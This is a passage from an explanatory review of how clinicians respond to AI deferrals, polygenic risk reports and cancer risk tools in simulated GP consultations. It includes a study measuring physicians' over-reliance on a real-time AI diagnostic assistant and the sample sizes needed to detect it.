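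### Why a deferral might lead to less treatment

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that clinicians took a deferral to mean that the AI had found no disease. They had all passed the knowledge check, but could have forgotten the right answer a few cases later. This explanation fits the diagnoses, where clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer. It fits the treatments less well, because clinicians who read "defers" as "no disease" should also give fewer unneeded treatments, and the rate of these hardly changed (40% without AI, 41% with the deferral). However, the estimates for unneeded treatment are very imprecise, so the study could have missed a real fall.

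Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. A clinician might see a high score for COPD and a blank for pneumonia, decide that COPD explains the breathlessness, and stop looking for other causes. This would be less likely with a polygenic tool for a single disease, but it could easily happen with a report like eMERGE's, where a blank for diabetes might appear beside a "high risk" label for asthma.

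They also suggest that a deferral made the case seem harder and led clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to diagnostic error. This is the least convincing of the three explanations. Clinicians' average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a 1-to-4 scale, and worse thinking should have produced more errors of every kind, not just more missed disease.

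An older experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that telling people an AI had deferred improved their accuracy. It asked 198 lay people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on every image, but participants were told this for only half the images. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that people looked harder once they knew an image was difficult. A GP cannot work out what a missing polygenic score would have shown by looking harder.

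The same experiment bears on the open question of whether XPRS should print a percentile under an out-of-range warning. When participants saw both the deferral message and the AI's prediction, they were only about 59% accurate, so the prediction cancelled most of the message's benefit. If that holds for doctors, a tool should leave out any percentile that would need such a warning.

Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes displayed "No advice available". Both groups then received advice on two more decisions. Among people who considered themselves experts, those who had seen the AI withhold advice accepted this later advice more often (53% compared with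 38%). Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. With a real filter, confident specialists might also become more willing to accept wrong advice that the filter fails to withhold.

### Filters that don't know the answers

The Michigan filter used the correct diagnoses, which no hospital has in advance. This was a reasonable choice because it separated the effect of withholding predictions from the quality of the filter. But the results show how clinicians respond to an unusually good filter, and a real one would hide more correct predictions and show more incorrect ones.

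Withholding doubtful predictions might even make matters worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested filters based on a model's own uncertainty, using intensive care records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions. One of the better models had an AUC of 0.739 with all its predictions included. When its least certain predictions were hidden, the AUC, averaged over a range of thresholds, fell to 0.705, although it should have risen. The model often gave high confidence to wrong predictions and low confidence to correct ones, especially for conditions that were rare in its training data. Giving those conditions more weight in training raised the average AUC with filtering to 0.764. Polygenic scores have a similar weakness in under-represented populations.

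Much of the optimism about filters comes from studies without live clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that its deferral system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% on historical mammogram data. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated emergency departments in which a second model hid the first one's likely mistakes. When the AI was better than the clinicians, simulated clinicians who saw the filtered predictions outperformed those working alone. But the simulation assumed that clinicians kept their original decision whenever a prediction was missing, an assumption that the Michigan results call into question. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real concealment could affect trust and decisions in ways they did not model, and that a filter might withhold predictions for some groups of patients much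 more than for others.

### When a polygenic tool returns "no result"

A filter based on ancestry would do that. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients take a heart disease test validated mainly in Europeans, and the software withholds the score for any patient too genetically distant from the validation cohort.

| Patients' ancestry | Tested | Score shown | "No result" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly European | 850 | 833 | 17 |
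| Other | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 878 | 122 |

Overall coverage is 88%, but it is 98% in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one. The smaller group includes 105 of the 122 patients without a result.

One of them is a 58-year-old woman whose parents came from Nigeria. Her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other ordinary risk factors give her a ten-year risk of 10.4%, and her clinic offers statins at 10%. Her polygenic report reads "Heart disease: no result". The correct response is to offer the statin, as if she had never taken the test.

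Nobody seems to have tested whether her GP would read it that way, so what follows is an inference from other settings, not a finding about polygenic tools.

"No result" could mean that the test failed, that it found nothing worrying, or that nobody knows how to interpret her score. Doctors are used to reports in which finding nothing is good news. If the GP takes the phrase to mean "no raised risk", she may look like a borderline case, at 10.4%, with a reassuring genetic test, and the GP may decide to delay the statin.

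Patients make a similar mistake with single-gene tests. According to *Genetic tests as prophecy*, some women who test negative for a BRCA mutation conclude that they will not get breast cancer, although their lifetime risk is still about 10%. In *Is no news good news?*, most of the women with breast cancer who received inconclusive BRCA results felt relieved, but mainly because they avoided hard choices and awkward conversations with relatives. Their relief therefore doesn't show that they thought their risk was low. Doctors may misread such results less often than patients do.

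Suppose 40 of the 122 patients without a result should be offered a statin. If GPs missed 31% of them, as clinicians in the Michigan study did without AI, 28 would get the offer. If they missed 42%, as those clinicians did after a deferral, 23 would. Most of the patients who lost out would belong to the groups the filter was supposed to protect. These rates come from hospital emergencies and could be quite wrong for a GP who has a risk calculator and time to think.

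### Wording, fallbacks and the case for showing a weaker score

The Michigan message, "the model defers to you", didn't explain why the prediction was missing or suggest what to do next. A polygenic report could do both. The text below is an untested illustration.

> This patient's polygenic score is not reported because researchers have not tested the score in enough people with similar ancestry. The patient's inherited risk of heart disease may be high, average or low. Their ten-year risk, based on age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, is 10.4%. This is above the clinic's 10% threshold for offering a statin, and the missing score is not a reason to wait.

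The second paragraph probably matters more. The Michigan clinicians had already been told in the knowledge check what a deferral meant, in much the same terms as the first paragraph, and they still missed more treatments. A fallback to ordinary risk factors gives the doctor a figure to act on. It would also be easy to add to a report like eMERGE's for coronary disease, which already gives the risk with and without the polygenic score, because the software would only have to leave out the figure that includes the score. However, the fallback is only as accurate as the calculator behind it, which also needs checking in patients of the same ancestry.

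If a company refuses to run a test, the doctor has no blank result to misread. *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* describes how two American companies, Ambry Genetics and Myriad Genetics, once limited their polygenic breast cancer scores to people of European ancestry. Both restrictions ended when Ambry dropped its score and Myriad introduced one validated for women of all ancestries.

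*An apparent quandary* argues that it is unfair to withhold polygenic scores from African American patients until the scores work equally well in every group, because a patient can benefit from a score even if it works better for others. In the breast cancer data it cites, each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds of disease by 1.45 in white women and 1.23 in Black women. Compared with an average score, a score at the 95th percentile would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.8 for a white woman and 1.4 for a Black woman.

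That is a good argument where such data exist, since the report can then give the Black patient a smaller adjustment that the data support instead of leaving it blank. It doesn't help the woman in the heart disease example, because nobody has measured how well her score works. A developer who included an adjustment anyway would have to guess how much to shrink it.

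## Cancer risk tools in simulated GP consultations

In the experiments described so far, clinicians judged images or case notes with no patient present. A GP using a risk tool in practice also has to question the patient, enter the answers and explain the result, often within 15 minutes. In a simulated consultation, the GP does all this with an actor playing the patient.

Researchers have studied four cancer risk tools in simulated GP consultations. Only CanRisk, a tool for breast and ovarian cancer, can include a polygenic score, and the patient script published with the CanRisk study doesn't supply one. The simulations are therefore only indirect evidence about polygenic scores, but they show what GPs do with a risk estimate in front of a patient.

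### How a simulated consultation works

Researchers write a patient's history and train an actor to present it. *Evaluating clinician acceptability of the prototype CanRisk tool* (Archer, Babb de Villiers and colleagues, 2020) used a patient called Sarah Jones. She is 49, her mother had breast cancer at 70, and her sister had it at 49. The script also covers her weight, periods, contraception and drinking. She opens by asking for a mammogram. If the clinician shows her the risk graph, she points to the upper line and says it looks higher than expected. If she sees ovarian cancer mentioned on the screen, she asks why.

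Clinicians in England met the actor in their usual consulting rooms, while those in France and Germany read the same facts in a written vignette, which presented the whole history at once and included no questions from the patient. An actor gives details only when asked, so researchers can learn which questions a clinician avoids. One practice nurse thought the tool's question about stillbirths was "a bit horrible" and did not put it to either patient.

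*Evaluating a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough recordings. It studied Future Health Today, a tool that adds a prompt to the record of a patient with unexplained weight loss. In a mock clinic at the University of Melbourne, each GP saw one lower-risk and one higher-risk patient, both played by actors and called in from a waiting room. The researchers filmed the consultations, recorded the GP's cursor and clicks, and watched through a one-way mirror. Afterwards they interviewed the GP and the actor. They also showed two contrasting videos to six people who had had cancer.

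The other two studies took place in Australian GPs' own consulting rooms. *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations* (Chiang, Glance and colleagues, 2015) tested a program that estimates the chance that a patient's symptoms are due to each of several cancers. *The CRISP colorectal cancer risk prediction tool* (Walker, Bickerstaffe and colleagues, 2017) tested a program that estimates future bowel cancer risk and recommends a screening test.

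| Tool | Clinicians who saw actors | When they used the tool | Polygenic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCancer | 15 GPs | During the consultation, often after forming a plan | No |
| CRISP | 14 GPs | During the consultation, often after asking their own questions | No |
| CanRisk prototype | 37 clinicians, including 11 GPs | During the consultation | Optional, none in the published script |
| Future Health Today | 10 GPs | Before the patient came in, and sometimes again during the consultation | No |

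### One patient, ovarian cancer risks from 3% to 33%

One QCancer patient was a 55-year-old woman who felt bloated and slightly constipated. According to the published script, the tool puts her risk of ovarian cancer at 1.72%. When the GPs questioned the actors and entered the answers themselves, they got figures from 3.2% to 33.3%. For a 65-year-old smoker with a cough and stomach pain, their figures for lung cancer risk ranged from 9.4% to 40.5%.

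Chiang and colleagues checked the videos and found that the actors had presented the same complaints but the GPs had ticked different boxes for them. Some entered bloating as "abdominal swelling" and others as "abdominal pain". For constipation, some ticked "constipation", some "change in bowel habits", and some both. Ticking several boxes could inflate the risk estimate.

These differences could change a patient's care. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a 3% risk of cancer as an international threshold for urgent investigation. Every GP's estimate put the woman in the script above this threshold, although her scripted risk was below it. Chiang and colleagues do not explain why no GP came close to the scripted figure.

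A well-calibrated model can therefore give miscalibrated risks if doctors enter symptoms differently from the people who supplied its data. A laboratory calculates a polygenic score from DNA, so this problem doesn't affect the score itself, but it does affect a tool that combines the score with family history and lifestyle. One nurse in the CanRisk study worried that guesses about a patient's relatives could put the patient in far too high a risk category.

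Entering data also takes the GP's attention away from the patient. The CRISP prototype had up to 27 pages of questions, which Walker and colleagues later cut to at most eight. A GP who tried CanRisk called their own communication with the patient "terrible" because they had concentrated on the tool.

The inflated QCancer figures accidentally acted somewhat like planted errors, and some GPs noticed them. One thought a one-in-three risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was "way over the top" and expected to need another 20 or 30 minutes to talk the patient out of it. But the researchers did not report how many GPs accepted an inflated figure or ordered different tests because of it, so their study can't be used to measure over-reliance.

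They also changed the software during the study, making its diagnostic advice more noticeable and its disclaimer less so. This may have made the tool easier to use, but a developer worried about over-reliance would want evidence that doctors still understood its limits.

### When GPs overrode the tool

Experienced GPs often told the simulated patient their plan before they opened QCancer, the risk tool. If its estimate then contradicted them, even by a wide margin, they distrusted it. In three consultations, the GP never used the tool. Less experienced GPs were more open to it, and it did broaden some doctors' thinking. Two GPs who had been focusing on the patient's bowel said it made them consider ovarian cancer as well.

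Clinicians can be wrong to override a tool, and the GPs who rejected CRISP's advice were probably relying on it too little. CRISP follows Australian guidelines, which recommend a stool test for hidden blood for people aged 50 or over at average risk, and colonoscopy for those at higher risk. Many GPs preferred colonoscopy even for patients at average risk because they considered it the better test, but it is invasive and can cause harm. Walker and colleagues cite an estimate that for every million Australians aged 50 or over, 80,000 at average risk are over-screened with colonoscopy, while 29,000 at increased risk miss one they need.

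Walker and colleagues responded by adding a diagram comparing the benefits and harms of the two tests. Four GPs reviewed the revised tool, but the researchers did not report new simulated consultations to see whether the diagram changed anyone's recommendation.

In the weight-loss study, four of the ten GPs rejected the same stool test in favour of more direct investigations such as colonoscopy. One told the patient that a "poo test" would not add much. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite recent research showing that the test can help rule out bowel cancer in patients with symptoms, so the tool may have reflected newer evidence than the GPs were using. No GP ordered the recommended blood test for ovarian cancer, although only three saw a female patient.

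Otherwise, the GPs mostly did what the prompt recommended. All of them proposed endoscopy or a scan for the higher-risk patient, while some began with blood tests alone for the lower-risk one. It is unclear whether the prompt or the patient's history led to these choices, because no GP saw the same patients without the tool. One GP said none of the recommendations was surprising, and agreement with sound, familiar advice is weak evidence that GPs relied on the tool.

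In interviews, half of the GPs felt compelled to follow the prompt or, when asked, raised the ethical and legal consequences of ignoring it, although this pressure was not evident in their actions. One said "it makes me feel like it's a must", and another feared a malpractice suit if a patient later turned out to have cancer. Yet the GPs also thought that words such as "consider" left them free to decide. A label that leaves doctors free to override a tool may do little to ease their fear of doing so.

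Most of the GPs also did not use all of the prompt's features, which included links to further information and an explanation that appeared when they moved the cursor over the text. The researchers suggest that opening this material took too much effort, or that GPs trusted the main recommendation. Probably few doctors would read a polygenic tool's limits on use if they were behind a similar link.

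### What GPs told their patients

QCancer displayed a list of cancers with a percentage beside each, and many GPs found this too "confronting" to share with patients. A high figure could appear without warning, and the GP then spent the rest of the consultation reassuring the patient. Some GPs suggested replacing the numbers with red, amber and green, or showing the recommended tests first. Either change would make the conversation easier but an absurd figure harder to spot.

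GPs found CRISP's picture of small human figures easier to use than its graph of risk over time. One GP encouraged screening by pointing to the figure with cancer and saying "let's make sure that's not you". Another used the picture to reassure a patient at low risk. The graph was harder to explain because its vertical axis stopped at 20%, so a modest risk could look like a steep climb. Walker and colleagues redrew the graph and enlarged the picture to 1,000 figures, where a five-year risk of 0.6% is six figures instead of less than one in 100.

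Clinicians using the CanRisk prototype worried about seeing the result at the same moment as the patient. One genetic counsellor did not know what figure to expect, or how to explain it when the patient could already see it too. One clinical geneticist described forming an expectation first and looking for a mistake if the result is wildly different, but seeing the result with the patient leaves no time for this useful check. Archer and colleagues analysed interviews and questionnaires rather than recordings of the consultations, so they don't report what clinicians told Sarah Jones about her risk.

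The weight-loss prompt gave GPs more time to think, and they spent an average of 90 seconds reading it and the patient's record before calling the patient in. Half of them mentioned the prompt to the patient. Some explained why they were following or rejecting a recommendation, and one used it to introduce questions about depression. Others treated it as a private checklist. One GP avoided attributing advice to the software because that would have seemed like trying to distance themselves from the recommendation.

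Patients' reactions depended on how the GP handled this. One actor felt that the tool had put a barrier between patient and GP. A former cancer patient who watched the two videos thought the doctor was in charge in one and the tool was in charge in the other.

### How CanRisk produces one risk

CanRisk runs BOADICEA, the model that eMERGE uses for breast cancer. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's guide *CanRisk* lists the tool's inputs, which include family history, mutations in genes such as BRCA1, height, weight, alcohol, hormone use, childbirth, breast density on a mammogram, and a polygenic score.

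In simplified form, the model estimates a woman's yearly risk at each age as

yearly risk = baseline × effect of lifestyle, hormones and breast density × effect of genes

It sets the baseline so that the average risk across all women matches the population's breast cancer rate. It then adds up the yearly risks to get an absolute risk over a longer period.

A hypothetical 40-year-old woman has a baseline risk of 0.15% a year. Her lifestyle and hormonal factors multiply this by 1.2, and her polygenic score multiplies it by 1.8, giving 0.324% a year. If that rate stays constant, her ten-year risk is 1 − exp(−10 × 0.00324), or 3.2%. Without the polygenic score, it would be 1.8%. National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidelines class a risk of 3% to 8% between the ages of 40 and 50 as moderate, so adding the score would move her into a higher category.

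Family history needs more careful treatment. A woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer has probably inherited some of the variants that the polygenic score measures, so multiplying the two effects would count part of her risk twice. BOADICEA allows for this by modelling how relatives share genes. It uses each relative's exact relationship to the woman and age at diagnosis, and can use the ages of relatives who stayed healthy.

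If a woman has no polygenic score, the model averages over the scores she might have. The result can be well calibrated for a group of similar women but still too high or too low for her. CanRisk can't calculate cancer risks for men, for anyone over 80, or for women who have had more than one primary breast cancer.

In *Improving the communication of multifactorial cancer risk assessment results for different audiences*, Stutzin Donoso, Carver and colleagues (2024) redesigned the report with 34 patients, members of the public and health professionals. It begins with the woman's risk over five years, ten years and up to age 80, shown with pictures of 100 dots and a graph comparing her with the population. A second section gives GPs more detail about her risk category. The polygenic score is in a third section, mainly for specialists, so a GP who stops reading before then might not notice whether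 the calculation included one.

Professionals wanted the report to recommend next steps, but the researchers left these out because they fell outside the tool's intended purpose and because medical advice differs between countries. This avoids telling doctors what to do based on one estimate, but it does not help doctors who are unsure what the estimate means for the patient. A GP in the earlier simulation had summed up CanRisk's approach as "this is the risk, deal with it, GP". The people who reviewed the new report rated its clarity, but the researchers did not test whether they interpreted the risks correctly.

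### How many women the polygenic score reclassifies

The score makes a big difference to who crosses the NICE threshold for referral to a specialist. Frost, Ficorella and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of NICE criteria with the BOADICEA multifactorial risk model*, studied 1,258 British women under 50, 392 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They weighted the results to represent women in the general population. With the polygenic score, 26.5% of women qualified for referral, compared with 11.9% without it. Their figures imply the following results for 1,000 women:

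| | Referred with the score | Not referred with the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred without the score | 78 | 41 | 119 |
| Not referred without the score | 187 | 694 | 881 |
| Total | 265 | 735 | 1,000 |

The score changes the decision for 228 women, of whom 187 gain a referral and 41 lose one. Yet it barely improves discrimination, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.76. Both versions underestimate risk somewhat, and the one with the score predicted about 81 cancers for every 100 that occurred.

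Using the full model, 26.5% of women would be referred, including 35% of those who developed breast cancer within ten years. Referring the same number of women at random would have included 26.5% of those cases. This comparison may slightly understate the model's performance, because nearly all the referred women qualified through their risk up to age 80, and some may develop cancer later. Still, a GP should not assume that a referred woman is likely to develop cancer, or that a woman who isn't referred is safe from it.

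The model's accuracy in other populations is also uncertain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to comparison of NICE criteria*, the statistician Adam Brentnall points out that everyone in the analysis was white and that it left out breast density, which predicts risk about as well as a polygenic score.

Experts disagree about whether finding these women helps them. The epidemiologist Paul Pharoah argues that no good data show that screening or any other intervention improves outcomes for high-risk women under 50. Brentnall replies that a British randomised trial found fewer breast cancer deaths among women screened yearly in their 40s. Until they settle this, it will be hard to say exactly how much weight a GP should give a moderate-risk result.

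### CanRisk-GP: from actors to real patients

CanRisk-GP tests whether it is feasible to offer the assessment through general practices in and around Cambridge. Stutzin Donoso, Archer and colleagues (2025, *CanRisk-GP protocol*) planned to invite about 5,000 women in their 40s and recruit 1,000. Each woman enters her family history and other details in an app and can provide saliva for a polygenic score based on 309 variants. The laboratory estimates her genetic ancestry, which the researchers use to compare her score with the appropriate population and choose a suitable version of BOADICEA.

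The researchers send the report to the woman and her GP. Women at moderate or high risk, or with certain warning signs in their family history, are advised to make an appointment. This avoids two of the problems in the simulations, because the GP doesn't have to enter the data during the consultation and can read the result beforehand.

GPs also receive six training videos totalling 40 minutes. *Primary care online training on multifactorial breast cancer risk* (Stutzin Donoso, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested the videos on 35 GPs and practice nurses, with a questionnaire before and after.

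| Measure | Before | After | Rise as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (0–10) | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8% |
| Self-rated knowledge (5–25) | 14.6 | 21.4 | 34% |
| Confidence (5–25) | 12.8 | 16.9 | 20% |

The participants' confidence rose more than their knowledge, and about a quarter scored worse on the factual questions after the training. Some of the extra confidence may be welcome, because many GPs feel unprepared to discuss genetics. But a doctor who feels much more knowledgeable after learning only a little could become more willing to accept a doubtful result. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because the researchers did not measure how participants used CanRisk and had no untrained comparison group.

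CanRisk-GP could provide some evidence, because the researchers planned to record 20 real appointments and check whether GPs follow the training when they explain risks and options. However, only women with a raised risk or a worrying family history are asked to book these appointments, so the recordings can't show whether a near-average result falsely reassures a GP, for example when the woman comes in months later with a lump.

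The study will include assessments with and without the polygenic score, but the women choose which to have. Those who provide saliva for the score may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the score's effect. Calculating each woman's risk with and without the score, as Frost and colleagues did, would be a fairer comparison.

The main result, how many women take up the offer, was due by the end of August 2026 according to the protocol, but it seems not to have been published by early December. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *A feasibility study of offering breast cancer risk assessment to women* (2024), was last edited in May 2026 and lists the study as closed to recruitment but continuing until January 2027. To move on to a full trial, the study needs 16% uptake, a 60% response to follow-up questionnaires, and 80% of women receiving their risk and an offer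 of advice or referral. None of these criteria concerns the quality of GPs' decisions. A separate randomised trial in NHS genetics clinics, ISRCTN's *CanRisk-ClinGen* (2023), was still running in July 2026.

### How far to trust the simulations

These simulations used small numbers of volunteer GPs. Chiang and colleagues approached 29 GPs and recruited 15, paying each $300. All ten GPs in the weight-loss study worked in cities. Samples of this size can reveal a problem, such as the different ways of entering bloating, but can't show how common it is. If three of ten GPs followed a wrong result, the true proportion could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

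Being watched probably changed what the GPs did. In the QCancer study, they said they felt obliged to use the tool and were unusually alert to cancer because they knew what the study was about. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues reduced this problem by telling GPs only that they were testing software for chronic disease. All ten still read the prompt, whereas in a British study they cite, only 17% of GPs with access to a cancer risk tool were likely to use it. Simulations may therefore overstate how much attention doctors pay to a tool in practice, and how likely they are to read a warning.

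The CanRisk study used written vignettes as well as actors, but its results do not show how much difference an actor makes. The clinicians who read the vignettes worked in other countries, were all genetics specialists, and had mostly used an earlier version of the software. Archer and colleagues also combined their answers with those of the specialists in England.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers mainly asked whether clinicians found the tools acceptable and could fit them into their work, and did not score decisions as right or wrong. They did not deliberately give clinicians a wrong result, or one for a patient outside the tool's scope, in any of the four simulations, and there is no plan to do so in CanRisk-GP. Researchers have measured over-reliance with software patients and an AI diagnostic assistant, but not with these cancer tools.

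Sarah Jones's script could include the error suggested in the previous sections with only small changes. The patient would have a high score that researchers have not validated in people of her ancestry. Recordings and interviews could then show whether the GP noticed the stated limits, what the GP told her about her risk, and whether the GP referred her because of the score or because of her mother's and sister's medical history.

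## An AI diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026), a Spanish study, comes closest to measuring over-reliance in a live conversation. Family physicians questioned software patients aloud while an AI assistant suggested diagnoses on the screen, and the researchers counted how often the physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant. By comparison, the simulations with actors included no deliberately wrong results, and most of the experiments that did used fixed images or case notes.

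The assistant did not use genetic data, so the results are indirect evidence about polygenic tools. The method is more useful here than the results, because researchers could adapt it to a polygenic report.

### How the consultations worked

Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service each held 20 voice consultations over the internet, 260 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the patients, using written cases that gave each patient's age, symptoms and examination findings. The researchers instructed it to answer only what the physician asked, never to reveal the diagnosis, and to refuse requests for scans or laboratory tests.

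The assistant, made by Medsys AI, transcribed the conversation and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggestions for further questions. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. It had no access to the written case. The researchers did not plant any of its wrong suggestions.

A computer randomly assigned each case to have the suggestions shown to or hidden from the physician. They were visible in 140 consultations and hidden in 120, and every physician worked under both conditions. At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses in order of preference. Three other family physicians judged whether these were correct, without knowing whether the suggestions had been visible.

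Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases. The true gain could plausibly be from 3 to 23 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were also more accurate with the assistant (57.0% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

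### Counting the mistakes physicians make on their own

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations. In 29 of these (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

The figure of more than half may overstate how often physicians follow bad advice, because a physician and an assistant who hear the same misleading symptoms can make the same mistake independently. If a patient with a clot in the lung describes a cough and chest pain, both might settle on pneumonia. The assistant could also pick up an error from the physician, because a physician who suspects pneumonia will mostly ask about pneumonia, and the assistant had no information beyond that conversation.

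To find out how often this happens, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations and recorded its suggestions without showing them to the physicians. The physicians could not have copied these suggestions, so any mistake they shared with the assistant was one they had made independently.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All consultations | 140 | 120 |
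| Assistant's suggestion wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched it | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

If the physicians had matched the wrong suggestion at the 40% rate seen when it was hidden, about 21 of their 51 diagnoses would have matched it anyway. Seeing the suggestion may therefore have caused the other eight or so matches, or 16% of the 51. Quoting only the 57% match rate among physicians who saw it would make the harm look more than three times as large.

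Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this distinction into the definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define it as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation, given that the AI's recommendation ≠ the person's own)

In the Spanish data, about 60% of physicians would have disagreed with the wrong suggestion without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by about 17 points. Dividing 17 by 60 gives a rough estimate of 28% for reliance on wrong suggestions. This assumes that nobody abandoned a diagnosis because the assistant also suggested it.

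The same calculation for correct suggestions gives about 50%. When the assistant was right, physicians' first diagnoses matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not. The physicians seem to have accepted correct suggestions more readily than incorrect ones, although both estimates are very imprecise.

Matching a wrong suggestion is an indirect measure of harm, because a physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another is no less accurate than before. The published counts also seem to show how often physicians were right when the assistant was wrong. When suggestions were visible, physicians made 79 correct first diagnoses, 73 of which matched a correct suggestion. That leaves six correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion (12%). When suggestions were hidden, the same subtraction leaves 14 in 47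 (30%). The difference of 18 percentage points is of borderline statistical significance in a simple test and was not one of the study's planned outcomes.

### The hidden baseline's strengths and weaknesses

The usual alternative, reviewed in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), is to compare a person's decisions before and after they receive advice. That would not have worked in the Spanish consultations because the suggestions appeared and changed while the patient was still talking.

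The hidden baseline has its own weakness because the wrong suggestions were not identical in the two conditions. The assistant's suggestions depended on what the physician asked, and in the assisted consultations it also prompted those questions. It was wrong about equally often in both conditions (36% and 39%), which is reassuring, but its prompts could have led physicians to collect answers that made a wrong suggestion look better supported.

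Studies with real patients can also hide an AI tool's suggestions from clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The company randomly gave half of its clinicians a tool that reviewed their notes and displayed a red alert for serious problems. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts that nobody saw.

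In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red-alert problems unresolved than clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Without this comparison, Penda might have credited the tool with every problem its users fixed. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's users then left fewer alerts unresolved.

Over the whole rollout, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, according to independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. But Penda's measure counts every resolved red alert as a success, even if the alert was wrong, so it can show when clinicians ignore a tool but not when they trust it too much.

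### Why the result was inconclusive

After adjustment, physicians' first diagnoses matched wrong suggestions in 55.8% of consultations when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% when they were hidden. The margin of error on this 17-point difference runs from −2.7 to +36.8 points, so the data are compatible both with no over-reliance and with a visible suggestion misleading more than a third of physicians.

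Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had been more definite in a June preprint, *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reported a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.94, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 3.41. The counts in the published version give the same unadjusted odds ratio, but a simple calculation puts its margin of error at about 0.87 to 4.34. The published version is the better source, because the preprint's margin, if based on the same counts, is as narrow as one would expect from about twice as many consultations.

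A standard formula shows how many consultations it would take to settle the question. The calculation that follows is not from the Spanish study. It uses the formula for comparing two proportions given in *Statistical primer*:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of wrong-advice consultations needed in each condition, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 57% and 40%:

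n = [1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.696]² ÷ 0.17² ≈ 135

A common correction for small samples raises this to about 146, and **about 140 consultations with wrong advice per condition** is a reasonable target. The Spanish study had 51 in one condition and 47 in the other, which gave it only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Because the assistant was wrong in 38% of consultations, collecting 280 wrong suggestions would take about 740 consultations, or 37 physicians doing 20 each. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, the target would rise to nearly 390 per condition.

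The formula treats every consultation as independent, but consultations by the same physician tend to be similar. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) show in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that such grouping can raise or lower the number of consultations needed. Suppose each physician has ten wrong-advice consultations, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. If each physician works under only one condition, the usual adjustment multiplies the target by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, giving 266 per condition. If each physician works equally under both, differences between physicians largely cancel out, and the target falls slightly, to about 126.

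That reduction holds only if wrong advice sways all physicians about equally. If a few are much more suggestible than the rest, researchers would need more physicians, and extra consultations with the same 13 would not help much.

### Limits of the Spanish study

The researchers chose 40 cases for their difficulty, so the assistant probably helps less in ordinary practice. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted physicians had done, with an average of only three attempts per case. A case could count as easy because the few physicians who tried it happened to get it right, and the assisted physicians would then tend to look worse by comparison.

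The physicians also had no reference tools in either condition, though in practice they could look things up or ask a colleague. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which all 50 physicians had their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those who could also use a language model and 74% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reference tools might also help physicians catch a wrong AI suggestion.

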